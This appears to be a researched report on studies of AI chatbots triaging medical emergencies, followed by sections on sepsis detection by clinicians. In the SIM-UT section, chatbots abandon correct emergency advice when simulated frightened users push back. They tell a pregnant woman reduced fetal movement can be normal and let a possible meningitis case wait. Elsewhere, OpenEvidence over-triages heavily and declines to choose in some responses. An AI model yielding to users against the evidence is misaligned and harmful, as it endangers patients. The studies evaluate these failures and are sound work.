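An OpenAI spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, and told Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, that it continuously updates the model.

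The complaint about conversation has some basis. The researchers told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message and to choose a single letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such rules matter. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the relative's comment or the obstacles to care, to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original prompt and also rewrote each case in a patient's words, keeping the facts the same. The models answered the rewritten cases once in ordinary prose and once with a single letter. Two LLM judges converted the prose answers into letters.

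The table shows how many answers advised the patient to go to the emergency department, with ChatGPT Health's results from the Mount Sinai test for comparison. It gives both counts where the judges disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, prose answer | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
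| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Under-triage overall | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

Given the same facts, the same six models missed 17%, 50% or 21% of the emergencies, depending on the format. They missed 35% in a fourth format, which used the original wording without the rules about how to answer.

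Every miss in the prose answers was a C, one level below emergency, but the advice was often more urgent than a C. In a typical answer about ketoacidosis, the chatbot told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no letter for "today", and the judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they marked this answer as C, which officially means being seen within 24 to 48 hours.

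Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the prose answers made the need for more urgent care depend on something the patient would have to check or report, and 37% asked at least one question. In a real chat the patient could reply, and the advice might change.

### Was the reference standard right?

A doctor on the Macquarie University team in Sydney reviewed 24 of the models' answers without knowing how the judges had scored them. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases. In a follow-up on 15 disputed answers, the doctor's own choice of care fell within the reference standard's range only six times. Two of the 24 answers were about the symptom-only emergencies. The doctor read both as recommending C, and thought C was appropriate and safe.

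That is one co-author's opinion of two answers, so it doesn't overturn the reference standard, which three doctors set using guidelines. But it makes the symptom-only asthma case a weak basis for a headline. That case accounts for 15 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses. Without it, the miss rate would be 18 of 48, or 38%.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues have also backed away from their first claim. An earlier version of their paper, titled "Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure", relied on 17 scenarios that LLMs had written under a doctor's direction. Five models scored 6.4 percentage points higher on these scenarios with natural messages than with exam-style prompts. On an asthma case, three of the five chose the letter for emergency care in at most six of 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when they could answer in prose.

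With the Mount Sinai vignettes, the effect reversed. Accuracy across all 60 cases was 78.7% for natural messages with prose answers and 81.8% for the original prompt. The researchers now say that the evidence does not support their earlier claim as a general one, and they have added "only" to the title. They also accept that their design can't fully separate whether the models gave different advice in different formats or the judges scored similar advice differently.

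### Which misses can't the format explain?

The Sydney team did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They point out that it had missed one of the four basic vignettes they used, so its 51.6% is not the right figure to compare with theirs.

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on the Mount Sinai study, made a closer comparison in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. They ran all 960 prompts through OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors that looks up medical sources before it answers. It under-triaged 25% of the emergencies with symptoms only and none of those with measurements, or 12.5% overall. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 18 of the same 32 emergency prompts with measurements.

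Having to choose a letter can't explain that gap, because both chatbots had to do so. The six models in the Sydney study also sent both patients to the emergency department whenever they were given the measurements and the original prompt. The most likely explanation is therefore something about the January version of ChatGPT Health, perhaps its small model. OpenEvidence's caution also led it to over-triage 68.0% of the mild cases and decline to choose a level of care in 65 of the 960 responses.

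Like ChatGPT Health, Claude Opus 4.6 did poorly on the symptom-only cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 conditions of those two vignettes with the original prompt. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only seven of 16 asthma messages and nine of 16 ketoacidosis messages, an overall miss rate of 50%.

The Mount Sinai team doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the Sydney study. Its closest response is in the *Peer Review File*, where a referee suggested letting ChatGPT Health respond freely. The team replied that single-letter answers make the scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that it had tried no other wording and added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. It also argued that ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better in real use, because the messages in the study were tidier and more complete than anything a worried person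 would type.

That argument is reasonable but incomplete. People do leave things out, as the Oxford study found, but in a real conversation the chatbot can ask for what is missing. More information also didn't always help, since ChatGPT Health missed ketoacidosis only when it had the blood results. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* says the team plans to test updated versions.

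### Urgent cases that emerge over several messages

CARE-BENCH, the staged test by Hua and colleagues, avoids part of this dispute. It classifies "get seen today" as advice to seek urgent care, so that answer would not count as a miss. It also lets the models answer in prose and ask questions.

In one of its published examples, a patient first reports severe abdominal pain a couple of weeks earlier, frequent urination and continuing back pain. In the next message, the patient reports blood in the urine, weakness and nearly fainting when standing up. At that point, the right advice is to be seen the same day.

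Urgent care was the right answer at 51 such points in the test. On average, the 11 models recommended it 72.9% of the time when given only the patient's text, and 75.8% when also given the researchers' short safety instruction. HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model, lowered both averages by missing 86.3% of urgent cases without the instruction and 56.9% with it. The other ten missed about 21% on average, with or without the instruction.

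Those similar averages hide large changes in individual models:

| Urgent cases missed | Patient's text only | With the short instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 37.3% |

Each case is worth about two percentage points, so GPT-5.5's 9.8% miss rate represents five missed cases, and small differences between models mean little. Still, an instruction to be safe made five of the 11 models miss a larger number of urgent cases. The instruction also asked them to be brief, which may have led them to leave out some warnings.

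With the instruction, the most common wrong response to an urgent case also changed, from asking for more information to recommending a visit to a professional without saying it was urgent. That recommendation may end the conversation, whereas a question at least keeps it going.

CARE-BENCH has a less authoritative reference standard than a panel of experienced doctors. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and labels from real medical exchanges, and a public health doctoral student and a medical trainee checked the ones that raised concerns. The researchers also capped replies at roughly 225 words, which may have affected 14.3% of the replies given without the instruction. A reply cut off before its warning would count as a miss.

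### Psychiatric emergencies

Chatbots did much better in a test of psychiatric emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly between 25 and 29 March 2026. GPT-5.4 wrote 112 vignettes about problems such as psychosis, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and a psychiatrist checked them. The chatbots again had to choose one of four levels of urgency.

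The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.8% to 15.9%) because the responses came from only 28 emergency vignettes. As in the ChatGPT Health test, every miss was one level too low, and the chatbots advised assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers also asked 50 clinicians to rate the cases. The chatbots missed 8.1% of those that at least three quarters of the raters considered emergencies.

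The chatbot gave a high confidence rating in all 23 misses, but 95.6% of all its ratings were high, so the rating gives readers little help in spotting a miss. ChatGPT Health's ratings were no more useful. Its reported confidence averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and this small difference was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the vignettes.

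The low miss rate came with a lot of over-triage. In 763 of their 786 errors, the chatbots recommended more urgent care than was needed. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most.

Making the chatbots choose a lettered category doesn't seem to have mattered much here. When the researchers removed the four categories in a second run and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies, compared with 94.4% before. This differs from the asthma and ketoacidosis results, perhaps because the psychiatric messages, with a median length of 564 words, contained all the necessary information. Few people in a crisis would write that much, or that clearly, so the 5.5% figure may be optimistic.

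ChatGPT Health also has a safeguard for suicidal users, a banner with a crisis line number. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and not every time for those four. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms. It never appeared when the message also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

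### Are newer models better?

No published test of emergency triage appears to cover a model released since August 2026, so these miss rates may not apply to the latest chatbots. The psychiatric test suggests that newer models are not necessarily safer. It included an older and a newer model from each of four families. The newer model's recognition of emergencies was 7.1 percentage points higher for Claude Sonnet, 4.2 higher for Grok, unchanged for GPT-5 and 3.6 lower for Gemini Pro. With 28 emergencies per model, even the largest change amounts to two cases.

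*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (autumn 2026) reports that six models answered correctly 89.11% of the time across 50 vignettes and generally recognised emergencies well. But half of the vignettes were emergencies, so a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

In the other, much larger study, *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) ran 10,030 cases from real emergency department records through two versions of an LLM triage tool, one of which had a set of triage rules. The tool sorted patients into five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. The version without rules under-triaged 13.1% of all cases, compared with 29.8% for the version with rules.

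Both versions did worst with the sickest patients, giving too low a priority to 67.1% and 85.1% of level 1 cases. The version without rules nearly always put these patients at level 2, one step down. The version with rules put 45.1% of them at level 3 or below, even though it gave the same level each time the researchers repeated a case.

Everyone in the records was already in an emergency department, and the tool was used to assess how long they could wait there. These figures therefore don't measure how often a chatbot would fail to send someone at home to hospital.

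### What the missed emergencies have in common

Missing measurements are the clearest common factor in the missed emergencies. OpenEvidence missed emergencies only when it was given symptoms without measurements. In the Sydney study, all eight misses with the original prompt came from the symptom-only asthma vignette. When the models answered in prose, the two symptom-only vignettes accounted for 39 of the 48 scores below emergency.

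People at home usually have no measurements either, but someone with type 1 diabetes would normally have a recent blood sugar reading, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out. A chatbot could ask for that reading.

ChatGPT Health's handling of ketoacidosis is the main exception, and it points to a different problem. The chatbot was given the dangerous result but put too much weight on the normal ones. It also put too much weight on an asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences. In the psychiatric test, chatbots often identified that a patient was deteriorating badly, but assigned the less urgent level because the patient wasn't suicidal or violent. In all of these cases, the absence of a danger sign was relevant but didn't mean the patient was safe.

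A user's message can also include reassurance, such as a relative's comment making light of the symptoms. ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence answered clear-cut cases consistently despite such comments. Claude Opus 4.6 was less consistent on the two emergencies described only by their symptoms, and its recommendations varied most when the message included such a comment.

Those comments came in a single message, before the chatbot had given any advice. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the user argues back. It studied three health chatbots that people in India, South Africa and Kenya use on WhatsApp, running each on MedGemma, a medical model from Google, and on either ChatGPT or Claude. An LLM played the users, some of whom minimised their symptoms because they were frightened, short of money or unable to miss work.

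Both kinds of model recognised emergencies at first but then backed down, although the user had added no new medical information. One chatbot agreed that a baby's reduced movements at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal", because the mother thought babies sleep a lot. Another agreed that a child with an ear infection, a bad headache and sensitivity to light could wait until the clinic opened in the morning, although these symptoms could mean meningitis.

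The lead authors work for UserTrace, a company that tests chatbots, and they designed some of the simulated users to provoke failures. Their examples therefore show that chatbots can back down in this way, but not how often they do so with real people. The examples still complicate OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT Health works best in conversation, because a test with only one message would have scored these chatbots as correct. Follow-up questions can help a chatbot find a missing symptom, but they also give a frightened user the chance to talk it out of the right answer.

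## Why is sepsis easy to miss, and how often do clinicians miss it?

Sepsis is easy to miss because it often looks like flu at first, and many of the signs that distinguish it can be found only by examining the patient or taking measurements. The best-known estimate is that clinicians miss about 10% of cases, but that figure comes mainly from hospitals. GPs seem to find sepsis harder to spot. *Management of sepsis in out-of-hours primary care* (Loots, Smits and colleagues, 2018) looked back at 100 Dutch patients whom a GP had examined in the three days before they entered hospital and went into intensive care with sepsis. The GP had noted sepsis as a possibility in only six of them.

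### What sepsis is

*Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis* (Kwok, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review of 26 studies, defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. This means the body's reaction to an infection starts to damage its own organs, such as the lungs, kidneys or brain. Hospital doctors grade the damage with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), and a rise of two points or more counts as sepsis. Much of the score depends on blood tests, so patients can't calculate it at home.

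In septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, blood pressure stays so low even after fluids that the patient needs drugs to maintain it. On average, 24.4% of patients die within 30 days of sepsis, according to a review of 170 studies cited by Kwok and colleagues. Many kinds of infection can lead to sepsis. In Loots and colleagues' full group of 263 intensive care patients, nearly half the cases had started in the lungs, and most of the rest in the abdomen or urinary tract.

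### One patient, hour by hour

The table below follows an imaginary 70-year-old man whose pneumonia turns into sepsis over 26 hours. Real cases can move faster or slower.

NICE's *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2025), the current guideline for the NHS in England, uses two ways of grading risk. It classes adults with suspected sepsis outside hospital as being at low, moderate to high, or high risk. Hospitals and ambulance crews use NEWS2, the National Early Warning Score, which gives up to three points each for breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature, plus two if the patient is on oxygen.

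| Time | What he or his wife could type | What a clinician could measure | NICE risk level | NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 7 pm | Aching, shivery, tired, slight cough | Temperature 38.3°C, 18 breaths a minute, pulse 88, blood pressure 134, oxygen 97%, alert | Low | 1 |
| Tuesday, 7 am | Slept badly, not hungry, a bit breathless on the stairs | 38.6°C, 22 breaths, pulse 104, blood pressure 118, oxygen 95%, alert | Moderate to high | 5 |
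| Tuesday, 3 pm | Fever gone, exhausted, "not himself" according to his wife | 37.5°C, 25 breaths, pulse 114, blood pressure 102, oxygen 93%, newly confused | High | 11 |
| Tuesday, 9 pm | Hard to wake, blotchy legs, no urine since 5 am | 35.9°C, 32 breaths, pulse 132, blood pressure 78, oxygen 89%, responds only to a voice | High | 16 |

Nobody could have diagnosed sepsis on Monday evening, because the patient had only an infection. Kwok and colleagues warn that researchers who review records often call early visits like this missed opportunities, without asking whether anyone could reasonably have made the diagnosis at the time. The most a doctor or chatbot could have done on Monday was to tell him which changes should make him seek care, and how soon, which is called safety-netting.

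On Tuesday morning his message still reads like flu, but his breathing and pulse put him at moderate to high risk. By the afternoon he needs an ambulance, although the message now includes the seemingly good news that his fever has gone. The best clue in the text comes from his wife, and it may be missing if he types the message himself.

Doctors can miss sepsis in real patients in the same way, even after seeing them. *Early recognition of sepsis; a diagnostic challenge for the general practitioner* describes three men, aged 49, 76 and 86, whom out-of-hours GPs had assessed repeatedly. All three had risk factors for sepsis and signs of it, but nobody recognised it until they reached hospital. The youngest went into intensive care after resuscitation.

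### Why a description of symptoms is weak evidence

Loots and colleagues recorded the first measurements hospital staff took from the 263 patients. All of them needed intensive care within a day, but no sign was present in every patient.

| Sign on arrival at hospital | Share of 263 patients |
|---|---|
| At least 22 breaths a minute | 78% |
| Pulse above 90 | 71% |
| Temperature above 38°C | 49% |
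| Altered mental state | 35% |
| Systolic blood pressure below 100 | 29% |
| Temperature below 36°C | 10% |

Half of these patients had no fever, which is probably the first sign most people check for. The most common sign was fast breathing, but people rarely count breaths and may not notice when breathing is fast. Someone described as "a bit breathless" could be taking 18 breaths a minute or 28.

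NICE tells clinicians not to use fever alone to rule sepsis in or out, and notes that older or very frail people, people having cancer treatment and people severely ill with sepsis may not develop one. Blood pressure can also be normal in a young person with sepsis, and the pulse may stay normal in an older patient or someone taking beta-blockers. According to *Diagnosing Sepsis in Primary Care*, frail older people often have confusion, falls or a loss of appetite instead of the classic signs, and doctors may attribute the confusion to constipation or a change of medicine.

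Confusion is an extra problem for a chatbot because the person typing may be the one who is confused. NICE asks clinicians to listen to relatives and to take extra care when a patient's history is hard to obtain, but a chatbot gets a relative's account only if the relative is there to type it.

Measurements help, but they don't reliably identify sepsis. The quick-SOFA (qSOFA) score is a short checklist of breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. In *Poor performance of quick-SOFA (qSOFA) score in predicting severe sepsis and mortality*, only 33 of 108 people (30.6%) with severe sepsis in an emergency department met at least two of the three criteria.

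### Which warning signs could someone report from home?

This table lists NICE's criteria for adults outside hospital. The last column is a judgement about what a patient or relative could tell a chatbot.

| | High risk | Moderate to high risk | Reportable from home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state | New change, with objective evidence | New change reported by the patient, a friend or a relative, or a sudden loss of everyday abilities | Yes, but mostly by someone else |
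| Breathing | 25 or more breaths a minute | 21 to 24 | Only if someone counts |
| Oxygen | New need for a high dose of oxygen | – | No, though a home oximeter shows the level |
| Systolic blood pressure | 90 or less, or more than 40 below normal | 91 to 100 | Only with a monitor |
| Pulse | Above 130 | 91 to 130, or a new irregular rhythm | Yes, by counting or with a smartwatch |
| Urine | None for 18 hours | None for 12 to 18 hours | Yes |
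| Temperature | – | Below 36°C | Only with a thermometer |
| Skin | Mottled, ashen or blue, or a rash that doesn't fade under pressure | Signs of infection, such as a red or weeping wound | Partly, and less easily on dark skin |
| History | – | Weak immune system, or injury, surgery or an invasive procedure in the past six weeks | Yes |

One item on the list is enough to put someone in the higher category, but a high temperature is not on it. Anyone with suspected sepsis and a high-risk sign should go for emergency care, usually by ambulance.

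A chatbot that asked the right questions could therefore get people to report more than they normally would. Few patients, for example, would think to mention when they last urinated. But the criteria would also produce many false alarms, since many people with ordinary flu have a pulse above 90. The hard part is suspecting sepsis in the first place, and the criteria are for patients in whom a clinician already suspects it.

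For hospitals and ambulances, NICE treats a NEWS2 score of 7 or more as high risk, 5 or 6 as moderate, 1 to 4 as low and 0 as very low. A patient who scores 3 on any one measurement needs a prompt review whatever the total. Clinicians can also raise the risk level if the patient has mottled skin or is getting worse. In other settings, NICE only suggests that clinicians consider using an early warning score.

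A person with a thermometer, a blood pressure monitor and an oximeter could collect nearly everything NEWS2 needs. Few households have all three, and oximeters can read too high on dark skin.

NICE says clinicians assessing a patient remotely should look for risk factors and for new changes in behaviour, circulation or breathing, then decide whether someone needs to see the patient in person and how soon. This is a more modest task than diagnosis, and it would be a sensible aim for a chatbot too.

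### How rare is sepsis among people with infections?

Most people with an infection never develop sepsis. Gulliford, Charlton and colleagues (2020), in *Probability of sepsis after infection consultations in primary care*, used records from 706 UK general practices between 2002 and 2017, which included 35,244 first episodes of sepsis. They wanted the chance of sepsis within 30 days of seeing a GP about an infection, and calculated it with Bayes' theorem:

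*Chance of sepsis after a consultation = (share of sepsis patients who had consulted about an infection in the previous 30 days × chance of sepsis in any 30 days) ÷ chance of consulting about an infection in any 30 days*

For men aged 85 and over, that is 0.26 × 0.000416 ÷ 0.05, or about 1 in 460. The next table shows the risk for patients who did not get antibiotics at the consultation.

| Age | Men and boys | Women and girls |
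|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1 in 18,500 | 1 in 16,700 |
| 25–34 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 45–54 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 65–74 | 1 in 770 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 85 and over | 1 in 215 | 1 in 320 |

The risk was highest after urinary infections, followed by skin infections and then coughs, colds and other respiratory infections. It was lower for patients who did get antibiotics (about 1 in 1,200 for the oldest men), but GPs chose who got them, so the drugs may not explain the whole difference. GPs recorded sepsis more often towards the end of the period, so the true risks may be higher than these averages.

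Between 14% and 26% of sepsis patients, depending on age and sex, had a consultation for infection recorded in the previous month. Some of the others probably went straight to hospital, and some may have seen a GP who recorded something else.

Sepsis is far more common among people who are already very unwell. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* studied 357 acutely ill adults whom out-of-hours GPs in the Netherlands visited at home. Their median age was 80, and 151 (42%) had sepsis.

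The risk among chatbot users as a whole is probably much closer to the general practice figures. But some users ask on behalf of ageing parents, as seen in the Copilot logs. For the same message about a fever and tiredness, the risk could be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 200 depending only on the patient's age, which people may not think to give.

### Telephone triage

A nurse on the telephone has roughly the same information as a chatbot, but can also hear a caller struggling for breath. In *Predicting sepsis-related mortality and ICU admissions from telephone triage information*, Loots, Smits and colleagues (2023) studied 155,486 contacts with Dutch out-of-hours services between 2017 and 2019. Each involved an adult with a possible infection whom a GP then saw in person. In 1,363 cases (0.9%), the patient needed intensive care for an infection within a week or died of one within 30 days.

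The nurses had put about 41% of those 1,363 cases in the lower three of six urgency levels. This figure understates the problem because the study left out callers who received only telephone advice, including any whom a nurse wrongly told to stay at home.

The researchers then built a formula to predict these outcomes from what was known at the end of the call, such as age, long-term illnesses and the main complaint. They tested it on 50,932 contacts from 2019. An alert for anyone with a predicted risk above 1% had a sensitivity of 82%, but only 4.5% of alerts were correct. That is roughly 9,000 alerts to catch about 410 patients, with about 90 missed.

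Even this overstates how well the formula works. Two of its strongest predictors were the patient's age and whether the service had arranged a home visit, so it partly relied on the nurse's decision that someone was too ill to travel. It was much worse at identifying who was in danger among patients who got home visits, and they accounted for 83% of the bad outcomes. Loots and colleagues concluded that it wasn't accurate enough to use on individual patients.

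A neural network and another machine learning method did no better than the simple formula, which suggests that the main limit was the information available, not the method. The formula had only a coded complaint such as "fever" or "general malaise". An LLM might do better because it could read everything the caller said and ask follow-up questions.

### What GPs and ambulance crews miss

Of the 263 intensive care patients in the 2018 study, 127 had contacted the out-of-hours GP service in the previous 72 hours. Sixteen got an ambulance straight away, 11 got telephone advice and 100 saw a GP. The median time from the call to arriving at hospital was 15.1 hours for the 11 who got telephone advice, compared with 1.7 hours for the whole group.

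The GPs suspected an infection in 57 of the 100 patients they saw. They had recorded fewer vital signs for the other 43. Several went to a cardiologist with suspected heart failure and received a drug that removes fluid from the body, whereas patients with sepsis often need fluids.

The GPs often chose the right level of care even when they missed the diagnosis. They noted possible sepsis in six patients but sent 64 to hospital at the first contact. Their decision not to send the other 36 is the closest human equivalent to a chatbot's under-triage. However, 36% isn't a fair estimate of how often GPs under-triage sepsis, because some of the 36 may not have had sepsis yet, and the study included only patients at one hospital who became ill enough for intensive care.

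Other studies of the first clinician to see a patient have similar results. In *Does Prehospital Suspicion of Sepsis Shorten Time to Administration of Antibiotics*, 277 emergency patients turned out to have sepsis or a severe infection. The paramedics and doctors who sent them in had suspected an infection in 124 (44.8%) and sepsis in 31 (11.2%). In *Early Identification of Sepsis by Emergency Medical Services*, ambulance crews suspected sepsis in two of 12 cases. That sample is very small, but in a Dutch study in Kwok and colleagues' review, ambulance staff failed to recognise sepsis in 86.2% of the 131 patients who had it.

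That 86.2% is the top of the range in the review, which starts at 0.6%. The range is so wide partly because the studies measured different things. The 0.6% is the share of 4,549 people, sent home from emergency departments with certain other diagnoses, who came back with sepsis within a month. It says nothing about what share of sepsis cases doctors missed. Some more comparable results are:

- In Italy, emergency departments gave a low priority to 33.0% of 11,508 patients with sepsis.
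- In one US health system, 22.1% of 3,468 sepsis patients had visited an emergency department in the month before they were admitted.
- In a US resuscitation area, which treats the sickest patients, doctors had not diagnosed sepsis within an hour in 17.5% of 275 cases. They also wrongly diagnosed it in 333 of 2,209 patients without it, so there were more false alarms than real cases.

Only a few of the 26 studies looked at care outside hospital, and many were available only as conference abstracts.

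### How sepsis compares with other dangerous conditions

The most widely quoted figures come from *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023), which combined earlier research on 15 dangerous diseases with the number of Americans who get each one every year. A "miss" means that a patient had the disease but did not get an accurate and timely diagnosis, so delays count.

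| Condition | Share missed (95% confidence interval) | Estimated deaths and permanent disabilities a year |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.5% (1.0 to 2.2) | 10,000 |
| Pneumonia | 9.5% (2.3 to 14.3) | 68,000 |
| Sepsis | 9.9% (2.8 to 20.6) | 79,000 |
| Stroke | 17.5% (9.5 to 27.3) | 94,000 |
| Blood clot in a vein or lung | 20.4% (17.0 to 23.9) | 35,000 |
| Meningitis or encephalitis | 25.6% (20.8 to 30.8) | 7,000 |
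| Aortic aneurysm or tear | 35.6% (21.0 to 51.7) | 21,000 |
| Spinal abscess | 62.1% (54.6 to 69.2) | 5,000 |

Doctors probably miss so few heart attacks because a heart tracing and a blood test give fairly quick answers. Sepsis has no such test. It isn't missed especially often compared with the other conditions in this table, but it is common, so missed sepsis causes more harm than any other missed condition listed except stroke.

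The sepsis figure is a weak benchmark for chatbots. Its confidence interval runs from about 3% to 21%, and the studies behind the infection and vascular figures came mostly from emergency departments and hospital wards, where staff can examine patients and order tests. The sepsis figure is also a rate of missed diagnoses, so it isn't directly comparable to a chatbot's under-triage rate, which is how often the chatbot recommends too low a level of care.

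Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that misdiagnosis of dangerous diseases of all kinds kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans each year (plausible range 598,000 to 1,023,000). The risk of such harm at a single medical visit is below 0.1%.

In *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial in the same journal, Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) accept that the problem is large but question how the team calculated harm. The team based every estimate on one average, that 30.8% of diagnostic errors lead to death or permanent disability, and adjusted it for the severity of each disease. The average comes from five studies with 374 harmed patients in total. Two were surveys that asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors are more likely to remember the errors that caused serious harm. Two others selected records that already showed signs of trouble.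 The fifth used voluntary incident reports, which miss many cases and may instead lower the estimate.

In their editorial, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also object that the main estimate includes secondary diagnoses, which are less likely to have harmed the patient. Without them the total falls to 549,000, which they consider closer to the truth. They would say only that errors contributed to these harms, because without a comparison group nobody can tell how many patients would have done better with a prompt diagnosis.

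This last objection matters a great deal for sepsis. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that clinicians miss the diagnosis in 9.9% of sepsis patients and that 5.9% of all sepsis patients are seriously harmed after a miss, which implies that about six in ten missed patients die or become permanently disabled. But about a quarter of all sepsis patients die within a month, including many whose doctors diagnosed them promptly. The criticisms cast less doubt on the miss rates, which come from a separate and much larger set of studies.

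### How much harm does a delay do?

Doctors broadly agree that sepsis needs fast treatment. NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis* sets a target of giving high-risk patients intravenous antibiotics within an hour of calculating their NEWS2 score in the emergency department. In the study of 277 emergency patients, those whose referrer had suspected an infection or sepsis got antibiotics sooner.

It is much less clear how many lives the time saves. Some studies in Kwok and colleagues' review found large differences in death rates. In one, 24.8% of patients died in hospital when doctors had first identified the wrong source of infection, compared with 13.7% when they had identified the right one, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups. In another, 25.5% died after late recognition and 10.3% after early recognition. But the late group also had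 more organ damage, which could be either a result of the delay or a sign that they were sicker from the start.

Other studies found no effect, and in the large Italian study, 2.3% of the patients whom staff had given a low priority died, compared with 10.4% of those they had recognised. Because the sickest patients are the easiest to recognise and the most likely to die, prompt treatment looks worse than it is, and the difference surely doesn't mean that delay protected anyone.

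Loots and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 2018. They found no link between delay and death, but argue that this doesn't mean delay is harmless, because very ill patients tend to reach hospital faster.

They did find that 41.9% of patients died when the GP had not suspected an infection, compared with 15.8% when the GP had. The detailed results don't support the wait at home as the reason. Among patients whom the GP did not send to hospital at the first contact, 22.2% died whether or not the GP had suspected an infection. The whole difference was among those sent straight away, of whom 56.0% died when the GP had not suspected an infection and 12.5% when the GP had. Perhaps the wrong diagnosis delayed the right treatment in hospital, or perhaps sepsis without obvious signs of infection is more deadly. The study had 100 patients, too few to tell which.

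Death rates in records also leave out some of the worst cases, because studies that start with hospital patients and look back for earlier visits can't include anyone who went home and died there. For all these reasons, these studies can't show how much an hour's delay adds to the risk of dying, or how many deaths a chatbot would cause by telling someone to wait until morning.

### What chatbot tests show about sepsis

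None of the 39 scenarios that Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health was about sepsis. The closest was bacterial meningitis, one of the textbook emergencies for which the chatbot always advised going to hospital. All 32 meningitis responses were about one patient with a headache, fever and stiff neck, and early sepsis is often much less distinctive.

Two other scenarios involved infections that can lead to sepsis: a kidney infection with fever, and a hot, swollen joint that might have been infected. For both, the doctors accepted either the emergency department or an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. That is reasonable for a kidney infection on its own, but it means the test could not show whether ChatGPT Health would detect that the infection had become more serious.

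Google's SymptomAI study included 29 infections, but its results don't show how many, if any, were sepsis. Neither study has enough sepsis cases to estimate how often a chatbot misses it, and using the miss rate for asthma or meningitis instead would be guesswork. Even a chatbot that recognized sepsis in all of 30 different patients could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%, about the same as the estimate for clinicians.

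## Do doctors in primary care diagnose better with a chatbot's help?

Doctors do somewhat better on difficult test cases with a chatbot's help, at least in the more recent trials. The clearest result from primary care comes from a simulation in Madrid, where family doctors listed the right diagnosis in about 62% of consultations without an AI assistant and about 75% with one. But doctors often ignore good suggestions and sometimes drop a right answer for a wrong one. None of these trials reported how often doctors missed a serious condition.

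*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, reports similar results from pooled studies. Doctors using an LLM did better than doctors working alone on several measures of diagnosis, but the effects vary and the risk of bias is substantial. Nearly all the trials used written or simulated cases. One exception is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which followed real patients in Kenya.

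For *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, Super, Bawa and Asan (2026) interviewed 15 Dutch and US primary care doctors who already used LLMs. The doctors consulted LLMs on complex or rare cases, or when they felt they were missing something. One Dutch GP described a very ill 60-year-old woman whose symptoms he couldn't explain. An LLM suggested a rare systemic disease, which he said was the correct diagnosis. He had already decided to send her to hospital, so the suggestion may have sped up her diagnosis but didn't change where she went.

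### GPT-4 in 2023

In November and December 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the trial that later studies are usually compared with, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They randomly assigned 50 US doctors to use either conventional resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, or those resources plus GPT-4. Of the doctors, 44 worked in internal medicine and only one was a family doctor.

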